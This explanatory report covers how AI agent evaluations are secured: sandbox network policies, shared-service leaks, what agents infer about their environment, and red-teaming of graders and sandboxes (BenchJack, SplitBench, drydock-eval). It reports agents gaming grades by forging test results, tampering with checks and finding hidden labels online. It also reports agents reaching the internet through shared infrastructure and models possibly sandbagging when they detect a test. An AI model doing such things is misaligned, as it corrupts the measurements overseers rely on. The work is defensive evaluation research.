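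CAISI runs coding evaluations offline because agents mostly used the internet to install packages, which evaluators can do in advance. Its cybersecurity evaluations allow package installation and access to a few specific domains, because agents there had more legitimate uses for the internet. For example, they read documentation and command summaries, and looked up the factors of large numbers in a public database during cryptography challenges.

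*ReproBAIT* (2026), which tests whether agents can build AI tools for biology, also uses an allowlist. Agents can reach only what they need to install packages, and the separate environment that scores their work has no network.

An allowlist's safety depends on the sites it includes. METR's sandboxes start with no internet access, and at the strict setting they normally reach permitted sites through a proxy that allows only read requests. An agent can therefore download a project from GitHub but can't upload changes to it. METR notes that the proxy restricts the type of request but not the information in it, so data can still leave in the address of a requested page. A permitted site can also give the agent the answer, for example when a package index offers a release published after the bug was fixed.

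Some evaluators have used the most permissive policy, open internet access, to measure the most a model can do. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the July 2026 tests covered by its incident report, and no agent escaped its virtual machine. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls to its cybersecurity environments, while trying to keep them realistic.

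The main argument against cutting off the network is that it makes the evaluation less realistic. Programmers look things up all the time, and an agent that can't may score lower than it would in real work. CAISI acknowledges that full access is sometimes necessary, or the most realistic way to measure the "ceiling" of a model's capabilities. But it says other tasks can be solved entirely offline, and for those the risk of cheating can far outweigh the benefit of access. It plans to keep monitoring how models try to use the internet and checking whether its policies still strike the right balance.

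The argument for open internet access is weaker for tasks taken from public projects. When a programmer works on a new bug, the fix usually isn't online yet, but in these benchmarks it often is, so the agent gets help that the programmer wouldn't have. Installing the necessary packages and documentation beforehand would keep much of the realism without exposing the fix. The argument is stronger for cybersecurity evaluations, where the purpose may be to find out how dangerous a model could be, and underestimating the danger could give false reassurance.

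Evaluators' scores are comparable only if they all use the same internet access policy. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading the other evaluators' published transcripts.

### Services that several runs share

An offline sandbox often still connects to services such as a model server or a package mirror (a local copy of public software packages). These services are outside the sandbox but part of its boundary. For example, a mirror may need internet access to fetch packages. If an agent can make the mirror send other requests, the agent has internet access too, whatever the sandbox's settings.

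In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting shared infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI has since built controls so that compromising one sandbox or supporting service isn't enough to give an agent access to the internet or other internal networks.

Shared services can also connect runs that should be independent. If one agent can store something where another can read it, the second may pass by using the first one's work. METR blocks connections between the sandboxes of different runs, whatever the task's settings. It also blocks the cloud provider's internal services, some of which issue login credentials. Both restrictions apply even when a task allows internet access.

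Some model developers provide tools that search the web or execute code on the developer's own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. An agent in a completely offline container could still find a published solution through web search. METR therefore treats turning on one of these tools as granting network access. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* takes the same precaution and disables Codex's built-in web search.

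Runs can also affect each other through a shared account, because a harness may save its history or settings there and the next run could load them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* clears this saved state before each independent run, keeping only the login and a minimal configuration. Agents that run at the same time get separate folders even if they share a subscription. An account can also have wider permissions than the agent needs, so METR's approach of keeping the model key outside the sandbox is safer when the harness allows it.

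### What an agent can learn from inside

Blocking outside access doesn't remove the information already in the sandbox. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes an experiment to find out how much OpenClaw, an open-source agent, could learn from that information. AISI put the agent in a sandbox where the only outside access was initially through internal proxies to language models, and told it to discover as much as it could about how and why it was there.

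The agent identified AISI by name from its network settings and security certificates. It inferred an employee's full name from a username, identified the cloud provider and hardware, and worked out how AISI routes and authenticates requests to models. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct an accurate timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI tightened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found new ways to recover the same information.

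AISI had asked the agent to look for all this, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would do so during an ordinary coding task. A stronger type of sandbox would have solved only part of the problem. A microVM might have hidden some hardware details, but the names and the research timeline came from settings and services that evaluators would still have to clean up or restrict.

An agent that can contact outside services might leak an employee's name or details of the internal network in a request, either on its own or because a web page contained hidden instructions. METR also limits what its error messages reveal. When its platform blocks a developer-run tool, the message doesn't name the setting that would allow the tool, because the model being evaluated may be reading it.

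The information can also affect the results. The OpenClaw agent concluded that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, and an agent that detects a test may behave differently than it would in normal use. It might even underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI notes that an unusually empty environment is itself a sign of a test, so removing every detail may not help. Evaluators can reduce the harm from a leak by removing names, credentials and records of other work, but the agent may still detect the test.

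Hiding the task's identity has similar limits. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* replaces each task's private identifier with a random one, so the agent can't use the identifier to look up the task or recall a memorized answer. A capable agent may still recognize a public task from what it sees while working on it.

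## Keeping the grade out of the agent's reach

An agent can influence its grade without escaping its sandbox, through the code it leaves behind. The sandbox limits what the agent can do while it works, but the grader has to run the agent's code afterward to test it. That code runs alongside the tests, often in the same process, where it can alter the tests, the program that runs them or the report they produce.

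*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how an agent's patch can interfere with its own grading on SWE-bench. The harness grades the patch from the output of tests that run in the same container. It restores a known set of test files, but the patch can add other files that change how the tests run. Wang and colleagues also built an automated auditor, BenchJack, which reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving any tasks.

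A stronger sandbox wouldn't fix this. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, distinguish the mechanism that enforces a boundary from the policy that sets what may cross it. A microVM enforces a boundary more reliably than a container, but the typical attack on grading uses access that the benchmark itself grants, for example by running the tests where the agent worked. Houlamy and colleagues' framework, SplitBench, changes the policy instead.

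Automatic graders for programming competitions have long run untrusted code. The advice there is to keep the trusted parts of the grader away from the submission and connect the two through a narrow interface. But a coding agent may submit a whole modified environment instead of the single program submitted in a contest.

### Six kinds of attack on a grade

Houlamy and colleagues collected known attacks from benchmark audits, studies of cheating, evaluation logs and an incident report. They sorted the attacks into six classes, each of which violates one of four goals for a secure grader.

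| Class | What goes wrong | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of evaluation information | The agent gets hold of expected answers, hidden tests or the conditions for passing | Mutual isolation |
| Tampering with acceptance checks | The agent changes the tests, the scoring code or the tools they depend on | Mutual isolation |
| Forged observations | The agent's code produces a false report of success, and the grader accepts it unchecked | Verdict integrity |
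| Malicious evidence | The agent's code produces output that breaks or misleads the program reading it | Verdict integrity |
| Cross-case interference | Something left over from one test changes the result of another | Test case isolation |
| Access-policy misuse | The agent contacts places the task doesn't need, or misuses a service it may use | Access control |

Mutual isolation means the agent and the grader work in separate environments, and the agent's work reaches the grader through one defined channel. Verdict integrity means only the grader decides whether a run passes, even when the agent's code controls the environment where the tests run. Test case isolation keeps each test from affecting the others, and access control limits the agent to the resources a written policy allows.

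Interference between tests can be hard to notice because each test may be sound on its own. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the tests for polyglot-c-py (the file that must work in both C and Python) run both halves of the program in one environment. One half can change what the other appears to do, so a program with a broken half can pass.

An early version of one SplitBench task used a number reported by the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so malicious code could have exhausted the host's memory by reporting a huge number. Houlamy and colleagues fixed this by putting a memory limit on the program that issues the verdict.

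Agents also combine weaknesses. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) studied 419 episodes of cheating in runs from three benchmarks. In 110 of them, the agent started from one weakness and finished with another, and in 106 of those the two weaknesses belonged to different classes, out of the seven the paper defines. Most often, the agent gained control of something the grader relied on, and the grader then read a false score or counted a failure as a pass.

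Zheng and colleagues use the term "fail-open handling" for a grader treating a crash, a timeout or garbled output as a pass. It isn't a separate class in SplitBench's list. An agent can trigger it on purpose, but an agent that isn't trying to cheat can also get credit this way.

### Where the tests run and who decides

Houlamy and colleagues compared SplitBench with several existing frameworks, including Harbor, Inspect, the SWE-bench harness, METR's Task Standard and SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs. Harbor runs agent tasks and hosts both Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a set of 113 long engineering tasks in software repositories. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behavior, uses an arrangement similar to SplitBench's.

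| Where the submitted code runs | Used by | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own container, with the tests | Terminal-Bench 2.0, METR's Task Standard, SWE-Lancer, many Inspect scorers | Anything the agent changed or left running can affect the tests |
| In a fresh container, with the tests | SWE-bench harness, DeepSWE v1.1 | The submitted code can still affect the tests and their report |
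| In the tests' container, as an unprivileged user | Harbor's Rewardkit Worker | The answers are in the same container, behind file permissions |
| In a fresh container, with the judge outside | SplitBench, MirrorCode | The judge can't see how the code arrived at its output |

The simplest arrangement is to grade in the agent's own container. As Harbor's *Task Structure* explains, Harbor copies the tests into the container and runs a script that writes the score to a file there. The tests can examine anything the agent left, including a running server or newly installed software. But they also depend on tools and settings that the agent could have changed. METR's Task Standard reduces this risk by giving the agent and the scoring code separate user accounts.

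Inspect is harder to classify. Its scorers run outside the sandbox, in Inspect's own process on the host, so the correct answer never enters the sandbox if a scorer only has to compare it with an answer read from a file. UK AISI's *Extensions* also documents limits of 10 MiB on a command's returned output and 100 MiB on a returned file, which offer some protection against oversized data. When a scorer has to run the agent's code, however, it typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, so its measurements depend on an environment the agent controlled.

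Running the tests in a fresh container avoids any tools the agent changed and any processes it left running. Harbor (2026) added this option in May. The task's author lists the files to copy from the agent's sandbox, and the tests run in a second sandbox with its own software, memory and network settings. Authors can install the test software in advance, which avoids failed downloads during grading. But the tests can use only the copied files, so they can't check a server that the agent left running.

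The submitted code still runs next to the tests in the fresh container. DeepSWE applies the agent's patch there before the tests start, so any file the patch adds is present when they run. The SWE-bench harness determines the result from the test log, and according to a comment in its code, a patch can write false results into that log. The harness detects false results only if the test command also ends with an error.

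### How much a fresh container helps

Zheng and colleagues estimated what six common protections would have prevented, each used alone. They took the 178 task packages in which agents had cheated and worked out which routes each protection would have made impossible. Running the tests in a separate environment removed the routes in 82% to 95% of the affected packages on four dimensions:

- whether the agent can see protected information
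- whether it can control things that belong to the grader
- whether undeclared files can enter grading
- whether the score comes from a trusted source.

No other protection removed any routes on the last two dimensions. Hiding the grader's files until grading starts had most of the same effect on the first dimension. Running the agent as an unprivileged user removed about half of the exposure on the first two. Reducing the agent's available kernel requests and administrator powers removed 2%. Blocking the network also removed 2%, because nearly all of these exploits were local. No protection affected fail-open handling or tests that fail to capture what the task is about.

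An experiment with live attackers had less favorable results. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automatically moved the tests of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into fresh containers and asked three models to pass without doing the work. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the move.

| What the attacker knew | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
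|---|---|---|---|
| The task only | 43.5 → 19.9 | 69.9 → 30.1 | 23.2 → 19.9 |
| Published exploit patterns as well | 88.2 → 3.9 | 95.4 → 18.3 | 23.2 → 3.3 |
| The grader's source code as well | 82.4 → 89.9 | 99.3 → 96.1 | 83.3 → 78.4 |

Published exploits mostly stopped working, probably because they were written for the old setup. Attackers who could read the grader succeeded nearly as often as before, and GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded slightly more often. The change didn't make the tasks harder to solve honestly, since each model's normal solve rate rose by about one percentage point.

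The two results are compatible. Zheng and colleagues counted known routes that a fresh container would close, but an attacker can try another route when one is closed. Their estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the benefit, at least against an agent that keeps trying to cheat and has learned how the grader works. For public benchmarks, it is safest to assume that an agent has learned this, because the grader's code may be in its training data.

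Grading also depends on which files evaluators copy into the fresh container. Zeng and colleagues built their initial list from whatever the reference solution changed, and it typically included the whole working directory. In one task, this let the agent's test files replace the real ones. Later repairs limited the transfer to the one file the agent was supposed to fix.

### Submitted code under a separate user

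Harbor has since added a tool for submitted code that still runs beside the tests. The tool, called Worker, was proposed in October 2026 and is part of Rewardkit, Harbor's package for writing graders. It lets a grader run the code as an unprivileged user inside the tests' container. The code can't change the tests or read the answers as long as the file permissions are right and the kernel enforces them. Terminal-Bench has begun to adopt Worker.

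Houlamy and colleagues, whose framework competes with the Worker, say it has some gaps. Task authors choose whether to use the Worker and which of its results to rely on. A grader that relies on the submitted program's own exit code (the number a program returns to signal success or failure) can still count a failure as a pass. All of a task's test cases also share one container. The Worker limits running time and output size, but leaves processor, memory and network limits to the container.

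This is probably still a much smaller change to an existing Harbor task than moving the answers out of the container. Whether it is enough depends on how likely an agent is to find a mistake in the permissions or a flaw in the kernel.

### One task through SplitBench

SplitBench assumes the submitted code has taken over the whole environment where it runs, so it never puts the expected answers there. Houlamy and colleagues call this design split verification, because the tests are run and the results judged in separate places.

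Their example, from DeepSWE, is a task to add stepped slices to the interpreter for ABS, a small scripting language. A step of 2 takes every second character, so `"abcdef"[::2]` must give "ace". A step of −1 reverses the text, and a step of 0 must produce an error message.

In the original benchmark, one test file contains the expressions, the expected values and the code that compares them, and it runs in the same environment as the agent's interpreter. SplitBench separates these parts and grades the work in five steps:

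1. After the agent stops, SplitBench compares the interpreter's source files with the originals and captures the ones that changed. It ignores the project's test files and build cache, so altered tests and leftover compiled programs stay behind.
2. It copies the changed files onto a clean copy of the original environment, builds the interpreter once and saves a snapshot.
3. For each case, it starts a new environment from the snapshot, with no network connection. A small program called an adapter receives a list of expressions, including `"abcdef"[::2]`, but no expected values.
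4. The adapter runs each expression through the agent's interpreter and returns whatever comes out, such as "ace" or an error message. SplitBench then destroys the environment.
5. SplitBench checks that the reply has the right format and isn't too large. A trusted program outside the environment compares each value with the expected one and issues the verdict.

The trusted program is called the Oracle in SplitBench, although elsewhere "oracle" often means the reference solution. "Judge" is clearer here.

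The judge checks the value each expression evaluated to, so a false report that all tests passed has no effect. The submitted code can take over the adapter and return any values, but it passes only if they are correct, and it has no access to the list of expressions until grading. If the tests are thorough, producing the right values amounts to doing the task.

A case is one test, or a group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. The stepped-slices task has 12 original tests with 109 inputs, which SplitBench runs as four cases. Each case starts from its own copy of the snapshot, so nothing left over from one case can affect another. In polyglot-c-py, for example, the C and Python halves now run in separate environments.

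Some tasks don't require running any code. In Terminal-Bench's chess-best-move, the agent looks at a picture of a chessboard and writes the winning moves to a file. The judge compares the moves in the file with the expected ones.

SplitBench counts a case as failed if the adapter crashes, runs out of time or memory, or returns malformed output. But if the fault is in SplitBench's own infrastructure, the run is invalid and gets no verdict. SplitBench also stores the evidence from every case, so evaluators can recompute a verdict without rerunning the agent.

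Evaluators can publish everything about the grading except the hidden data, such as the expected values, and a random seed. When the original test draws random inputs, keeping the seed secret prevents an agent that knows the judge's code from predicting them.

### Converting two benchmarks

Splitting a test this way takes a fair amount of code. For the stepped-slices task, the adapter has 57 lines of Python and 244 lines of Go, and the judge has 259 lines of Python. Houlamy and colleagues therefore had AI agents do the conversions. They tried to convert all 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1, and kept the original instructions, tests and conditions for passing.

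One agent converted each task, and a second looked for ways to break the result. They went back and forth until the reviewer approved. The reviewer found something to fix in 173 of the conversions that were eventually accepted, and in 67 at least one of the problems concerned security. Before accepting a conversion, Houlamy and colleagues graded four kinds of test submission with both SplitBench and the original grader:

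- The reference solution had to pass both.
- An unchanged environment had to fail both.
- Plausible wrong answers had to get the same verdict from both.
- Attacks on the grading had to fail SplitBench (it rejected all 429, while the original graders accepted 230).

Evaluators often leave out plausible wrong answers as a control when they check tasks. Here, the wrong answers tested whether the converted grader was as strict as the original, mainly where the two graders differed most.

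The agents converted 180 tasks, 68 of the 89 from Terminal-Bench and 112 of the 113 from DeepSWE. Their work took a median of just under two hours per task and would have cost a median of about $10 at public prices. The total cost for all 180 was about $3,000, so some tasks were much more expensive than the median. These figures leave out the coordinating agents and rework done after the conversion rules changed.

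To test whether converting the tasks changed how they were graded, Houlamy and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 in Claude Code and GPT 6.1 Sol in Codex on all 180 tasks. Each agent attempted every task twice in the original setup and twice under SplitBench. The researchers then graded a copy of the files from each run with the other setup's grader.

This gave 1,374 comparisons, and the two graders agreed on 1,356 of them, or 98.7%. The 18 disagreements had three causes:

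- In 12, the agent had changed the project's test files to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. SplitBench used the original tests, while the original grader ran whatever the agent had left.
- In five, all on the same DeepSWE task, the tests crashed and the original grader counted them as passed.
- In one, the agent's code depended on timing, so the same files could pass once and fail the next time.

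None of these was a mistake in a conversion. However, the agreement figure leaves out one such mistake: two of the conversions wrongly rejected symbolic links (files that point to other files), so SplitBench refused to grade seven of GPT's submissions. Even if all seven counted as disagreements, agreement would still be 98.2%. The comparison also leaves out five tasks whose original tests check something that a copy of the files doesn't preserve, such as a running server.

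Agents passed about as many tasks under SplitBench as in the original setup. In two runs of each, Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in the original setup and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 both times in the original setup and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The 134 may be chance, but SplitBench's tighter restrictions could also have lowered it. SplitBench turns off the model provider's web search, limits network access to listed sites and discards software installed outside the task's files. The median run took almost the same time in both setups, rising from 152 to 157 seconds for Sonnet and from 279 to 280 for GPT under SplitBench.

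High agreement shows that the conversions are faithful to the originals, but the originals can be wrong. The conversions keep the original tests, including any defects that the audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0 found in them. Evaluators would do better to convert a repaired version.

### What SplitBench cannot grade

Of the 22 tasks that did not convert, 14 were incompatible with the design:

| What the task needs | Tasks |
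|---|---|
| Special privileges or changes to system folders | 5 |
| A speed target | 4 |
| A running process as the result | 3 |
| Results outside the folders that SplitBench can capture | 2 |

All 14 are from Terminal-Bench. The other eight failed for practical reasons, such as being too large or having a reference solution that failed the benchmark's own tests.

SplitBench captures files, so a running service is lost when the agent's environment stops. Restarting it from its files wouldn't show that the agent had left it running. Speed targets are a problem because the submitted code controls the environment where it would be timed. For similar reasons, the design can't handle tests that need network access or depend on how a computation ran. A benchmark with many such tasks would have to leave them out, which would change what it measures, or grade them less securely.

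In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, the agent's code can forge the results of the regression tests, which check that existing features still work. The same was true in the original benchmark. A task can have thousands of these tests, and rewriting each one would have taken a lot of work, so these conversions accept the results that the project's own test program reports.

A forged regression report isn't enough for a pass, because the judge still checks the new feature by its values, but it could hide that a patch broke something else. The two graders also rely on the same reports for part of these tasks, so some of their agreement is unsurprising.

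### What the judge cannot see

Terminal-Bench 2.0, DeepSWE and their tests are public, so SplitBench can't stop an agent from using expected values it remembers from training or finds on a permitted site. Houlamy and colleagues recommend unpublished test inputs for benchmarks that need protection from this. SplitBench's proxy also has the usual weakness of an allowlist, since it controls which sites the agent can contact but not what it does there.

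The judge also can't check how the agent reached a result. If an agent is told to repair a sorting function but replaces it with a new one, the output is the same. The original grader would accept this too. Stricter tests can rule out some of these shortcuts, but only those the task's author anticipates.

Zheng and colleagues describe a harder case from Terminal-Bench 3.0. The task was to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer. One agent built a program that inferred this from the records, while another found the hidden labels online and converted them into the required format. Both submitted correct files and got full marks, even though the tests ran in a separate environment.

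Comparing outputs could not distinguish those two runs. People or monitoring software would have to review the record of what each agent did. SplitBench supports this review by logging every request to the model, outside the agent's control. It doesn't use the log for the verdict, because the agent writes much of the log's content and could mislead an automated reviewer.

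## Attacking the sandbox and the grader before trusting them

Keeping the answers away from the agent's code prevents many kinds of false pass, but the sandbox, the grader and the tests can all still contain mistakes. Evaluators look for these by red-teaming, or attacking their own setup before they rely on its scores. Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, argues from over a year of work on Terminal-Bench that this is essential even if the models being tested follow the rules. When people find that they can game a popular benchmark, its authors and the papers that used its scores as evidence lose credibility.

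### Planning an attack

Some attacks are scripts that each try one known trick and check the outcome automatically. They are easy to rerun after every change, but they cover only what their author thought of. Open-ended attacks can find more, and in most published work an AI agent carries them out. Bercovich built a system that runs such an attack on every task proposed for Terminal-Bench. It prompts an agent to pass the task by cheating, and the transcripts show which tasks are vulnerable before those tasks go live.

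The attacker may be given only the task, or it may also be given published exploits or the grader's source code. Evaluators often give it more information than an ordinary agent would have, which partly makes up for the possibility that later agents will be more capable.

An agent told to cheat sometimes just does the task, so a pass doesn't prove that an attack worked. Zeng and colleagues had three models attack 1,860 tasks from five command-line benchmarks without showing them the graders. Of the 4,848 runs that passed, an AI reviewer judged about a quarter to be honest solutions. The other 3,632 were successful attacks on 409 tasks, or 22% of the 1,860. People checked the first 49 of these tasks and found no false alarms.

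Terminal-Bench 2.0 did worse than average, with 47 of its 89 tasks (53%) open to attack despite efforts to prevent this. According to *every benchmark is broken*, a LessWrong post, each task had received about three hours of human review, and an agent had tried to cheat on every one. The later attack used newer models, which may be one reason it found more.

Once an attack succeeds, evaluators can repair the task or drop it. For *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long software tasks, the maintainers patch each exploit and revalidate the task before including it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping every automatically generated task that the developers' attacking agent passed with an insufficient or incorrect solution. This makes sense when new tasks are easy to generate, but the same rule would have removed more than half of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

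Evaluators also have to decide when to stop attacking. Zeng and colleagues stop when the attacker finds nothing within a fixed number of attempts, or after a fixed number of rounds of attack and repair. BenchJack, the automated auditor, stops when it can no longer build a working exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign. An attacker that finds no new exploits has reached the limit of its ability or budget, and a stronger one might find more.

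### Seven versions of drydock-eval

Nguyen published the full record of attacks on drydock-eval, including the versions that failed. AI agents built the software and wrote scripted escape tests for it. Separate AI agents then tried to break each version. A human approved the isolation, the machine time and the release.

| Version | Own escape tests passed | High-severity weaknesses demonstrated |
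|---|---|---|
| 1: a new container for each command | 52 of 52 | 4 |
| 2: the same design, hardened | 60 of 60 | 4 |
| 3: one container for each job | 98 of 98 | 1 |
| 4: filter added for requests to the model | 134 of 134 | 0 |
| 5: filter tightened | 159 of 159 | 0 |
| 6: filter tightened again | 191 of 191 | 0 |
| 7: final | 200 of 200 | 0 |

In the end, every version passed all its own tests, including the three with serious weaknesses. Version 2 passed 57 of its 60 tests at first, and reached 60 after corrections to the tests themselves. The builders found one of the nine high-severity weaknesses, and the separate reviewers found the other eight.

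All nine weaknesses were in what the host shared with the container. None of the attacks broke the container's own isolation or gained extra privileges. Five weaknesses arose when a program on the host handled files the agent had written, for example while installing software or cleaning up after a job. Three came from weak limits on disk space or the number of files. In one of these, the agent's code could fill 10 GiB of the host's disk in five milliseconds, so a monitor that reacts to rising disk use would probably have been too late.

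The ninth weakness was in the model server, which an agent could use to contact other systems. *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, also reports that publicly available models gained web access from "offline" test environments through unintended capabilities of common setups.

The scripted tests missed these weaknesses because they mostly checked the boundary the builders had in mind. They are still useful for catching old weaknesses that come back, but a perfect score on them is weak evidence that there are no new ones.

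The number of serious weaknesses in drydock-eval fell only when it switched from a container for each command to a container for each job. Hardening the first design hadn't reduced it. One likely reason the switch helped is that the host no longer had to handle the agent's files between commands. Reviewers still found some medium-severity weaknesses in versions 4 to 6, but none of medium or high severity in version 7.

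The 200 passes came from the copy that Nguyen used. The public release is a slightly edited copy with two tests rewritten, and nobody has run its escape tests in a container, so anyone who adopts it would need to repeat the tests on their own machine.

### BenchJack's audit of ten benchmarks

BenchJack attacks whole benchmarks by giving a coding agent the benchmark's code and guiding it through three stages. The agent first works out how grading works and where an agent's work can affect it. It then looks for known patterns of flaws, with help from ordinary code-scanning tools. Finally, it builds an exploit and runs it to see what score the exploit gets.

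Wang and colleagues made the score the target because it is easier to verify than a written claim about a flaw. To keep the attacks realistic, they required each exploit to go through the benchmark's official entry point, use a default or minimal agent, and rely only on information a model could see and actions it could take during a normal run.

The audit covered ten benchmarks of software engineering, web browsing, desktop use and other work. BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws in eight recurring patterns. The table shows how many benchmarks had each pattern as a main flaw, meaning one that directly enabled the exploit. Some benchmarks had two main flaws.

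| Pattern | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can influence | 4 |
| The agent can reach the answers | 2 |
| The grader executes text or code supplied by the agent | 2 |
| The grader only looks for certain words or strings | 1 |
| The scoring logic leaves out or mishandles a check | 1 |
| The agent's answer can manipulate a language model that acts as judge | 0 |
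| The agent has permissions it doesn't need | 0 |

BenchJack's score was near-perfect on nine of the ten benchmarks. The exception was AgentBench, a collection of quite different kinds of task, where the exploit worked on one part.

The total of 219 flaws is less informative than the scores. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and one that affects every task does far more damage than dozens that each affect one. Many also weren't exploitable on their own. Unneeded permissions, for example, were never a main flaw, but they can make another weakness much more serious.

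These results measure how much of a benchmark an attacker could fake. They don't show how often agents cheat, because BenchJack was looking for exploits and could read the benchmark's code in advance.

### Repairing one hole at a time

Wang and colleagues next had another coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked. But when BenchJack attacked the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and the share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

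The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Up to two more rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from near 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena (web browsing) and OSWorld (desktop use). These four had responded well to the first repair, so the result shows what patching can do for benchmarks that are already fairly well designed.

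Patching wasn't enough where the agent and the grader shared an environment or even a process, because a patch leaves the agent's code running beside the tests. Wang and colleagues call such flaws "design choices to be undone". The first step has to be moving the tests or the final judgment elsewhere.

Zeng and colleagues moved the tests of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into fresh containers, then tested how much repeated repair adds. AI agents attacked and repaired each task for up to 15 rounds, with each new attack targeting the latest repair. The attacker could read the current grader. All the agents used GPT-5.6-Luna, a weaker model than those that later tested the result. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attacks that succeeded after different numbers of rounds, and how often it passed when it attempted the tasks without cheating.

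| Rounds | Attacker knows the task only | Attacker has published exploits | Attacker has the grader's code | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1 | 18.3 | 96.1 | 94.4 |
| 2 | 18.3 | 10.5 | 76.8 | 92.8 |
| 5 | 13.1 | 7.2 | 72.9 | 91.8 |
| 10 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 67.0 | 91.5 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 5.2 | 63.1 | 91.2 |

Most of the benefit came in the first few rounds. The last ten rounds made almost no difference against an attacker that knew only the task. An attacker with the grader's code kept becoming less successful, but at the end it still succeeded in nearly two thirds of its attempts.

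Attacking again after each repair worked better than collecting exploits first and repairing once. After a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 72.5% of its attempts when it could read the grader. Letting the attacker in the loop read the grader also helped. Without that access, many weaknesses went unrepaired and the final attack success rate was 91.2%.

A repair can also make a grader reject correct work. To prevent this, the loop reviewed each patch, checked that known correct solutions still passed, and had a new agent solve the task honestly. Without these checks, the honest pass rate dropped to 71.2%. An attacker with the grader's code also succeeded somewhat less often, at 57.5%, so a damaged grader can look secure if judged only by its attack rate.

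In one case, a proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions but blocked a file that a new correct solution needed. The problem appeared only when the agent solved the task from scratch. Rerunning a reference solution, as most benchmarks do, would not have revealed it.

### The attacks on SplitBench

Houlamy and colleagues attacked SplitBench in two ways. The first used the 429 attacks prepared during conversion. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none. Conversions had to reject these attacks to be accepted, so SplitBench's result is less informative than the 230 successes against the original graders, which were already in use.

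The second was a new campaign against all 180 converted tasks. The attacker, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted each task twice, for a total of 360 attempts. In the limited-knowledge attempt, it had the task and a description of SplitBench. In the full-knowledge attempt, it also had all the grading code for that task, but not the expected answers.

The model's safeguards stopped 53 attempts, leaving 307. SplitBench rejected 243 of these, and the other 64 passed without solving the task. Two agents independently worked out the cause of each pass. They disagreed about one, which the researchers settled after consulting a third agent.

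| Cause of the pass | Limited knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake in converting the task | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Public answers only | 7 | 5 |
| Total passes | 22 of 139 | 42 of 168 |

No attack got through SplitBench's own mechanisms, but 47 attacks passed by exploiting weak tests in 34 tasks. One such test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in a file. On 20 of the 34 tasks, only the attacker with full knowledge succeeded. When Houlamy and colleagues gave the same 47 results to the original graders, 40 passed again, and the other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack.

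At least 34 of the 180 tasks (19%) accept work that doesn't solve them, whichever grader runs the tests. Ordinary checks often lack wrong answers to test with, and the campaign supplied them. Houlamy and colleagues plan to release all the successful attacks so that maintainers can fix the tasks. Future models may also learn from that release, which makes fixing the tasks more urgent.

In the three faked implementations, the submitted code took control of the program that ran the tests and produced acceptable results without implementing the requested feature or fix. The original graders rejected all three, but only because the attacks were written for SplitBench. An attack aimed at those graders would be easier, since the agent's code could report a pass without producing any correct values.

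The two conversion mistakes were simpler. One converted task didn't grade the server the agent was supposed to set up. In the other, a comment in the grading code revealed the answer. The AI reviewer had approved both tasks, although a careful human reader would probably have noticed the mistakes. The converter, the reviewer and the attacker all used Opus 5.5, so other mistakes that this model tends to overlook may remain.

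### What a failed attack leaves open

Houlamy and colleagues used a version of the attacker model approved for defensive security work, but it still refused some attacks, and its safeguards limited both of their campaigns. The second campaign made 360 attempts against the original graders, and the safeguards intervened in 264. Of the 96 attempts that finished, 71 passed without solving the task. SplitBench rejected 55 of those 71 when it graded the same files.

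That 74% success rate may not be comparable with the 21% against SplitBench, because the attempts that finished may not be typical. The safeguards may have stopped the most aggressive attacks, or those on particular kinds of task, so Houlamy and colleagues make no general claim from the second campaign. Refusals are a wider problem for red-teaming because an agent that cheats during a real evaluation might not recognize its actions as an attack, and so might not refuse.

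The instructions also told the attacker not to try to escape its container, gain extra privileges, send data to outside services, or attack the host, the network proxy or the program that forwards requests to the model. Without these limits, the safeguards stopped the attacker. The researchers reviewed the proxy code, the forwarder code and the container settings themselves. The zero in the table therefore covers the grading mechanism but not the sandbox around it. The drydock-eval attackers did test that outer boundary, and all their serious findings were there.

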